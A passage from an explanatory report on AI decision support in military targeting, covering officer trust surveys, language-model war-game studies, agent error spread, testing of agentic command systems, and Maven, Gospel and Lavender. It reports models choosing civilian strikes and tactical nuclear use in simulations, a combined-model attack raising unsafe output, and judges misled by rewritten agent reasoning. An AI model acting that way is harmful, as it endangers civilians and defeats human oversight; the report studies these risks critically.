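In November 2023 he extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate versions, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. West Point cadets, however, were warier of AI's accuracy than civilians of their age, so cadets may be more careful than other young people but less careful than the officers who will command them.

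Officers' attitudes also may not reliably predict what they do. Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may authorise AI-enhanced systems they distrust. The pilots who acted on a false fire warning showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour.

### Over-trust or under-trust?

Critics of military AI describe people who are far less reluctant than these officers. The AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that people under the time pressure of war simply approve a system's decisions. Fortune (2024) relayed accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that checks in Gaza took seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think such reports are probably incorrect.

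The experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to a machine when told its judgement. They are much weaker evidence that officers will catch a machine's mistakes on duty, because the experimental conditions mostly made mistakes easier to catch than they would be on duty.

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and contained ten identifications. An analyst on a 12-hour shift may examine hundreds of labels, most of them correct, and gradually stop checking them. A cadet taking the survey has no time to fall into that habit. Someone who considers a single strike in an experiment can also give it her full attention, unlike an officer who has 60 nominations and a deadline.

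It also matters whether people answer before or after they see the machine's advice. Participants in the aircraft task had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of that answer. In a headquarters, analysts often see the machine's label first. An analyst who opens an image with a box already marked "rocket launcher" has no answer of her own to defend. This difference in order may partly explain why members of the public adopted wrong advice in only 18 per cent of the relevant rounds, while students in the flight experiment followed 65 per cent of wrong directives. The tasks differed in many other respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of answering first.

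Soldiers can be wary of a machine only if they know one is involved. In the aircraft experiments and the Israeli study, participants were told the source of the information. In the chain of command, the software's label for the barn vehicle may reach the commander as a line in an intelligence officer's brief. If she reads "intelligence reports a launcher" instead of "the software identified a launcher", she may give it the greater trust that the Israeli participants gave to people. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an article from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes AI as pushing elements of judgement deeper into military systems. A commander is less likely to recognise a machine judgement the deeper it lies in those systems.

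Finally, an officer on duty makes decisions as part of an organisation. Her superiors may order her to process a certain number of nominations, or to accept any label above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from individual bias. An experiment that gives each participant a free choice cannot detect such errors, and training individual officers would do little to prevent them.

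Officers who are wary of an AI system may still authorise more attacks because it generates so many more targets. Shereshevsky gives a hypothetical example in which a human-led process identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers would authorise 80 attacks if they approved 80 per cent of the first group, but 7,300 if they approved only 40 per cent of the AI system's targets. Shereshevsky considers this increase a more profound risk than automation bias, even if every target is lawful, because armed forces have often held back simply because they lacked capacity.

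## Tests of language models and AI agents in command tasks

The soldiers and officers in these experiments received a machine's advice directly. Increasingly, another program receives the advice first, and a commander sees only what that program passes on.

In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly called the Department of Defense, launched a set of AI agents called Agent Network for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. The project builds on work by Palantir, whose software underpins the Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

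The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This assurance covers only the final decision. If agents search 10,000 records and offer a commander three options, they have already filtered out most of the records and all the other options. The commander can reject all three but may not know that another option exists.

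Other parts of the US military are also adopting agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an unnamed security official not directly involved in Agent Network welcomed the chance for staff to build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models suit data fusion and battle management better than older software, and that developers are already building, testing or selling them.

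The press release promises rigorous testing of Agent Network but includes no results. The closest public evidence comes from experiments with general-purpose language models, many of them conducted outside military settings.

### Choosing targets in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war to see what language models would attack. In each, a single model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the possible targets were military, five were civilian (such as a hospital or a refugee camp) and five were dual-use, serving both civilians and armed forces (such as a bridge or a power station).

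| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall counts every civilian strike as a breach of the principle of distinction, the rule that forces may attack only military targets. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the circumstances. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. If LLaMA-3.1 used them all, it chose civilian targets about 1.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, a planning system that proposed 1,000 actions would include about 14 attacks on civilian targets.

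The strikes also became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall used past conflicts to assign each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Long tasks may make models less careful, or the models may have been responding to a worsening war. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each model fought copies of itself.

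Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East to test for regional bias. The region had no significant effect on the number of civilian strikes, but two models attacked dual-use targets more often outside the South China Sea. Gemini-2.5 made 82 per cent more of these attacks in the Middle East and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe, and LLaMA-3.1 made 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe.

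Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. No humans played for comparison, and developers have since released much stronger models. The results are better evidence of differences between models than of how often a current system would propose an unlawful attack.

### Knowing the law and following it

Models can answer questions about the law of war correctly and still break it in simulations. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. GPT-4o tied for the highest score, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. When planning a campaign, a model has to recognise that a rule applies without a multiple-choice question pointing to it.

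*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the second task by asking nine models for decisions in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law, but violation rates approached 70 per cent among small models designed to run on limited hardware. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to save memory or withheld information. Asking a model to reason step by step before deciding reduced violations.

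These results matter for units at the front, which may lose their connection to a data centre and have to rely on a small model on a local computer. Testing the large model used at headquarters would not show how the small one behaves.

### Nuclear crises

Two studies from 2024 shaped later research on crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games between invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices changed with details of the scenario.

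Jensen and colleagues tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In about half of these, a nuclear-armed state had to choose whether to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and gave each model every prompt five times.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers in the escalation scenarios. They recommended either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The average rate was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the scenarios have no agreed correct answers.

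Many answers changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce a very different recommendation. Asking several times would reveal the instability, but consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

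In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents made its already extreme choices worse. The models used none of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

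Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained.

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of single answers but in 64 per cent of games. Part of the gap arises because each game has many turns. With a 2 per cent chance on each turn, a model would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, which was roughly the average length. The rest may come from the presence of an opponent, the goal of winning or the different list of actions. Because agents work over many steps, their answers to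 single questions are a poor guide to how they will behave.

### How errors spread between agents

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a false statement harms a group of agents. In its main task, which was not military, agents built on three Qwen language models answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers connected the agents in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a mesh, and inserted a factual error into either the input shared by all the agents or one agent's input.

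When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When all of them received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. In one mesh it dropped from 38 to 8 per cent. The largest model was the most accurate without the error, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received it.

A wrong entry in a military database resembles the shared error because several agents may read it, and another agent may then count their reports as separate evidence. A fault in a camera that only one agent uses is less dangerous because the other agents have different information.

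*From Spark to Fire* (2026), also about agents outside the military, uses a model similar to those for infectious diseases. In the early stages, an error spreads faster than agents correct it if:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which an agent picks up an error from another, δ is the rate at which agents correct errors, and ρ(A) rises as the network becomes more densely connected. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. If five agents all exchange messages, ρ(A) is 4, and the error spreads because β × ρ(A) is 0.4, which is greater than δ. If four of the agents communicate only through the fifth, ρ(A) is 2, the product falls to 0.2, and the error tends to die out. Simulations with fitted values closely followed the observed spread of errors in several types of network.

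Designers can limit the spread of errors by improving correction or removing connections, but those connections also carry warnings and corrections.

### Whether another model catches the mistake

A headquarters might ask several models the same question and accept the majority answer. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

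A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the legal questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because the vote included weaker models. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

Models' confidence may not help much in spotting shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, and the paper presents this comparison as exploratory.

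Better models may be worse at catching one another's remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different developers, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. An army that buys its planning agent and its reviewing agent from different companies may therefore get a less independent review than it expects. Two accurate models may still make fewer errors in total than two poor ones.

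These tests measure whether models make the same mistakes when they work separately. A reviewing model, by contrast, sees the first model's work and has to judge it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites two warnings from research on such judges. On the first benchmark to include expert labels for agents' recorded steps, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

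A second model, like the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*, is probably most useful when it examines the original evidence. If it reads only the first model's report on the barn vehicle, it may find a contradiction in the text but cannot see the water tank in the photograph.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues (August 2026) examined whether existing military tests could establish that agents are fit for command and control. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and found that agents weaken all eight.

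| What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test examples from each | Agents devise new sequences of actions during a task |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The system's connections to other software stay fixed | Agents may gain new tools and helper agents after certification |
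| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Test results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories change an agent's behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays the same | Agents change their priorities as circumstances change |
| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents receive inputs that other agents write during the task |
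| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents adapt, delegate and work quickly, so there is more to watch and less time to act |

Two of the review's scenarios involve an agent that uses radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports to maintain a shared map for a group of warships. In the first, the agent looks for gaps in the map and decides which sensors to query. The map's completeness therefore depends on the agent's own judgement of what is missing. If it wrongly considers a strait well covered, it will not request the sonar data that would reveal a submarine, and the officer will see a map that looks complete.

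Test results are also harder to interpret when the agent chooses which sensors to consult. In a test of how bad weather affects accuracy, the agent may consult different sensors during a storm as well as receive poorer data from each. If accuracy falls, testers cannot easily tell whether the poorer data or the agent's choice of sensors was responsible.

In the second scenario, a new watch officer takes over the map. The agent has kept both the observations and its own conclusions from the previous watch, without marking which is which. For example, it may have inferred from a ship's route that the ship was a fishing vessel. The new officer sees "fishing vessel" on the map and may assume that somebody identified it by sight. The agent may also base later inferences on that label. Current procedures do not call for a new test because the software version is the same, even though the agent's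 memory has changed since testing.

### Why tested parts do not make a tested whole

Engineers usually test components first and then check how they work together. This saves effort because the connections between components follow a fixed specification, so earlier test results remain useful. But AI agents often communicate in ordinary language that they write during the task, so an agent that performed well on the testers' messages may respond differently to a vague or mistaken message from another agent.

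A plan can also fail when every part is sound. In another of the review's scenarios, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid on its own, but the three assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. The fault appears only when a coordinating agent combines the plans. Human staff might have noticed it while talking to one another, but the system has replaced those conversations.

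Richard and colleagues cite an experiment that shows a similar effect in AI safety. An attacker who used either of two models alone got unsafe output in less than 3 per cent of attacks, but combining the models raised the figure to 43 per cent. This was a deliberate attack rather than a failure of military planning, but it shows that testing models separately for safety can miss what they will do in combination.

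Testing the whole system is necessary but difficult. The number of possible combinations rises quickly with each added agent, and random variation between runs can hide real effects. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation.

The review did not test any agents. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems mostly from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and also interviewed about a dozen experts. Classified programmes may already have solutions. Some of the experiments above support parts of the argument, particularly on unstable answers and the spread of errors, but none used fielded command systems.

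### What testers could still establish

Richard and colleagues argue that testers can still support narrower claims about agents if the necessary methods mature. For the warships' map, the claim that "the agent maintains an accurate picture" is too broad. A narrower claim might be that, in specified waters and with six named sensors, the agent marks inferred identities as inferences in at least 99 per cent of cases.

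To support such a claim, testers would have to define the agent's role and the conditions in which it may operate. They would need to examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer, since a correct map might result from a lucky guess. Developers would also need to write some rules as code that blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a track to a weapons program without approval.

Testers would then have to repeat each task enough times to measure how much the results vary. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 per cent under those conditions. This calculation would not apply if the agent remembered earlier trials, or if its operators later connected it to another sensor.

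Some of the evidence therefore has to come from monitoring the agent in service. Richard and colleagues recommend giving test results an expiry date, assigning responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, and reopening approval when the group of agents or its behaviour changes. Many of the methods they suggest are new, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

Even these narrower claims do not cover the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues do not assess how to test it, because doing so would require experiments with human operators and a reliable measure of how the agent normally behaves. The Department of War's assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision depends on this assumption. Richard and colleagues argue that until there are standards for how much an operator must understand, how much time she needs and how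 many agents she can watch, promises of human oversight are based on her presence rather than on evidence that she exercises control.

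## Evidence from exercises and systems in use

Armed forces have tried decision-support systems in exercises for more than twenty years and now use them in wars. The software almost certainly speeds up planning and targeting, but it is much harder to establish whether it also makes decisions more accurate.

### The CADET planning trials

Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe CADET, a planning aid they built for the US Army around 2000. CADET took a commander's outline of an operation and expanded it into a detailed plan of up to 500 actions, with estimates of enemy reactions, losses and supplies. This took about 20 seconds, while a staff of three or four typically needed two to eight hours.

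To test the quality of CADET's plans, the researchers took five scenarios from past Army exercises and the plans that human staffs had written for them. They used CADET to plan the same operations, and a retired officer changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. They then made two versions of every plan, one that looked computer-made and one that looked handmade, with spelling mistakes.

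Nine judges, most of them serving Army and Marine officers, each graded four plans on a scale from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had produced them. A grade of 5 meant typical current quality. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, which was not a significant difference. However, the judges disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 2, and made only 36 assessments, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a full point.

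The time saving was much clearer. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including review, compared with an estimated 16 for a human plan. The 0.4 figure excludes time spent entering the commander's outline, which the researchers expected to arrive in digital form.

An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, then tried CADET in a more realistic setting. Two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels did the same planning tasks, one by hand and the other with a set of decision aids that included CADET. The team with the aids finished much faster and produced plans of comparable quality, and Kott and colleagues report no sign that the aids encouraged planning by the book. But with only one team using each method, a difference in skill between the teams could have hidden an effect of the software.

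Neither trial tested whether officers would notice a bad plan. The judges graded the plans on paper, and nobody carried them out, even in simulation. Users also struggled to understand CADET's timetable of actions, although it followed the Army's standard format. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a chart works well as shorthand for a planner's own reasoning, but poorly for presenting somebody else's. An officer who spends 20 minutes reviewing a plan of 500 actions has an average of 2.4 seconds for each.

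### Twenty people for two thousand

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the Maven Smart System in August 2020. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system had become central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had required 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it.

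The saving is impressive, but the two teams worked nineteen years apart, so it reflects improvements in computers, communications and sensors as well as the effect of AI. The comparison also measures only staff numbers, not the share of targets that were correct.

A smaller team has less time to check each target. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations in a shift, 20 people had 14.4 person-minutes for each, whereas 2,000 people would have had 24 person-hours. The loss of scrutiny is probably less than this hundredfold difference, since many of the 2,000 presumably spent their time copying and passing on data.

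### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In a May statement to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), said that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Stanley also said that Maven had over 50,000 users and that targeting timelines had shrunk from days to seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

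Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one map. It also proposed which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. Since late 2024 it had included Anthropic's language model Claude, which commanders could use to list targets by type and rank them. After an attack, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Military Times reports that the software also drafted legal justifications for strikes. An officer could therefore receive a target, its rank and an argument for the attack's legality from the same system. If all three relied on one wrong record, an officer who treated their agreement as confirmation would be counting that record more than once.

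The claims about speed concern different tasks. Elsewhere in his statement, Stanley said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still described a 72-hour cycle for planning air missions in advance. "Seconds" therefore probably refers to individual steps, such as matching a target with a unit, rather than the whole process from first image to attack.

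The total of 13,000 also does not show how many targets the software proposed. According to Military Times, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Staff may have taken many of the other targets from prewar lists.

### How often the software recognises objects correctly

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. As Military Times summarises them, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

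These figures are at least two years older than the Iran war, and the software may have improved considerably since then. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately, but he gave no error rate.

The figure of "60 per cent accuracy" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 vehicles and missed the other 40, or that 60 of every 100 labels it sent to analysts were right and the other 40 were wrong.

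Software that is less accurate than an analyst may still be useful because it can examine far more images. Suppose analysts have time to examine 1,000 images containing 100 vehicles, and they find 84 of them. Software that finds 60% of vehicles would find 6,000 if it examined 100,000 similar images containing 10,000 vehicles. It would also produce many more false detections, which somebody would have to remove.

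Confidence scores do not always help with that task. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. Accepting only labels with a score of at least 0.9 would have given an officer little protection from this program's errors. Good image recognition also does not protect against an outdated record, which appears to have been the problem in the strike on the school in Minab.

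Accuracy also depends on what the enemy does to hide its equipment. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. He was describing drones, but camouflage would also reduce the number of detections that reach Delta, Ukraine's system for sharing a digital picture of the battlefield. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with Maven and the Israeli systems because all of them draw on many sources of intelligence, usually to support targeting.

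Israel had much better conditions for surveillance in Gaza. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that militants there have no real air defences, so aircraft can watch the territory almost constantly. The main dispute over Israel's systems concerns whether a person belongs to an armed group, which a camera cannot see.

### How Gospel and Lavender produce targets

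The Israeli military uses a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose tunnels, buildings and other structures as targets, and another, Lavender, to score people. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes both systems, largely from the accounts of anonymous current and former personnel.

Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. An analyst reviews each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine generated 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the Israeli military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

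Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The score can rise if the person is in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appears in Hamas files, or often changes phone numbers and addresses. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person may become a target. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israel routinely ran its AI systems at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent.

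Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabelled learning". In this method, developers give an algorithm data on suspected militants and on a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The algorithm learns which features the suspects have in common and looks for those features in the others.

Such features can change meaning during a war. When families flee their homes and lose electricity, many people also change addresses and phones. A feature that once helped to distinguish militants may then raise the scores of displaced civilians.

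### The 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second review

Ynet reports that the military approved extensive use of Lavender after the intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that it was 90 per cent accurate. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes the other 10 per cent as misidentifications even by the system's own lax criteria. If that error rate holds for everyone the system flags, 1,000 of every 10,000 people on the list are not members of an armed group.

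The error rate will change if officers lower the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 10 per cent of them are wrongly flagged. A lower threshold adds 5,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 30 per cent are wrongly flagged. The list then contains 2,500 errors among 15,000 people, or about 17 per cent. An accuracy check done before the change would no longer apply.

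The public accounts also do not explain how the sample's reviewers established who was a militant. If the reviewers relied on the same phone records and files as Lavender, they could have repeated its errors.

Officers told +972 that they spent as little as 20 seconds approving a strike, and that many checked only whether the target was a man. The National also reports a 20-second review. Checking the target's sex can reveal that a woman is using a flagged man's phone, but it cannot distinguish a militant from a male teacher or police officer. It would therefore remove few of the errors on a list of mostly men.

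The Washington Post reports a wider range, from three minutes to five hours per review. The accounts may describe different steps, since an analyst could spend hours on a name before someone else approves the strike in seconds. RUSI says targeting procedures are believed to vary between sectors and commanders, so neither figure necessarily applies to the whole war.

Several of the Post's sources describe checks that weakened. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed two pieces of supporting human-derived intelligence, but the military reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any supporting intelligence. Soldiers also used facial recognition to confirm that a flagged person was at home. The matches appeared accurate, but they did not show that the person was still an active member of Hamas.

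An analyst could open a prediction to see the evidence behind it, but senior commanders also could not tell from the reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said an officer must approve every recommendation. The military has described Lavender only in general terms, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

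That description is hard to reconcile with what its own officers have said in public. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. The presentation is good evidence that Israel had a system that predicted who belonged to armed groups, and this evidence does not depend on anonymous sources.

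The claims about error rates and rushed reviews are less certain. They come mainly from anonymous officers, who could face prosecution for describing military technology without permission. The claims are more credible because several news organisations have reported similar accounts, though some of those organisations may have spoken to the same people. An official requirement that an officer approve each target does not rule out 20-second reviews.

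### Thresholds that commanders set

Later reporting focuses more on the commanders' own rules. The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians. According to Country News, the investigation drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

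One of those rules limits how many civilians an attack may be expected to kill. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimony, puts the limit in the Gaza war at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, and The New York Times puts it at 20.

An example shows how much this limit matters. Suppose an army attacks 100 people whom it considers low-level militants, and 10 of them are misidentified civilians. If each attack also kills 15 bystanders, 1,510 civilians die. A perfect classifier would have prevented the 10 mistaken attacks and saved 160 civilians. A limit of one bystander per attack, with the same faulty classifier, would have saved 1,400. Actual attacks may kill fewer bystanders than the limit allows, or more if the estimates are too low.

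The estimates are machine judgements too. According to the Post, the Israeli military counts civilians in an area by combining drone images with signals from smartphones. Human Rights Watch argues that data from phone masts is too imprecise for this purpose, particularly after power cuts stopped people from charging their phones. The count may miss a family whose phones are dead. The organisation also found what appeared to be operational data in the code of an Israeli military website, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

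These findings show that a better classifier would not have solved the main problem if commanders were prepared to accept such losses. The software still matters, because a permissive rule does more damage when a system supplies enough targets to use it every day.

### Lawful targets and the erosion of restraint

Shereshevsky developed his warning about the large number of lawful targets with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The law of war forbids some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, and permits attacks on enemy forces without requiring them. Commanders may therefore hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to attack more targets. Decision-support systems remove much of that capacity limit, so the amount of destruction can move closer to the maximum the law allows.

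The rule of proportionality does not prevent this, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If 1,000 attacks each kill two civilians and each passes the test, 2,000 civilians die without a breach of the rule.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider one remedy that would presume an attack planned with such a system is illegal if it is expected to harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Another would allow attacks that harm civilians only when the target is high-value. Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would struggle to define "high-value", and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

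The same destruction might occur without AI, and Shereshevsky treats this as an open question. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the 20th century with paper maps and human planners. An army that wants to continue bombing can lower its standards for a target or attack areas instead of individual buildings.

Some evidence from Gaza suggests that the supply of targets did matter. According to the Post's sources, Israel's target bank ran low early in the war, and the military used Gospel to refill it and keep up the pace. Without Gospel, the bombing might have slowed, but the military was also relaxing its rules, so commanders might have found other ways to continue. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites independent researchers who estimated that about a third of Gaza's buildings had been damaged or destroyed by December 2023, but we cannot tell from that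 estimate how many of those buildings would have been spared without Gospel.

Supporters of faster targeting also argue that it saves lives by shortening wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made this argument to the Post. If twice as many attacks a day ended a war in less than half the time, total harm could fall. The Gaza war had lasted 14 months when he spoke, which gives the argument little support there, though nobody knows how long the war would have lasted with slower targeting.

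### What outsiders cannot learn

To judge any of these systems, outsiders would need to know how many targets it nominated, how many of those were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones people rejected. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 covers only targets that US forces struck. The figure would be the same whether software had nominated 14,000 targets and staff had rejected 1,000, or software had nominated 130,000 and staff had rejected nine in ten.

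Even a high rejection rate would not prove that the review worked, because staff might reject valid targets that were unimportant or that they lacked the aircraft to attack. Outsiders also cannot tell which attacks involved AI. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where Israel used its AI tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. A list of buildings wrongly attacked would therefore not show whether the errors came from a classifier, an old record or a human source.

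The armed forces themselves may not know some of these facts. To measure errors, somebody has to establish afterwards who or what was at the site of a strike, which is difficult when the building has collapsed and the enemy controls the area. The New York Times found that Israel routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. Military Times cites a Politico report that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. At one strike a day, that person would need more than 35 years to check 13,000 strikes.

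## Inquiries into false warnings and mistaken shootdowns, 1979 to 2024

Official investigators of warning and air-defence systems could read the computer recordings and question the people at the screens, so they were able to examine those systems more closely than outsiders have examined Maven or Lavender.

### False missile warnings at NORAD

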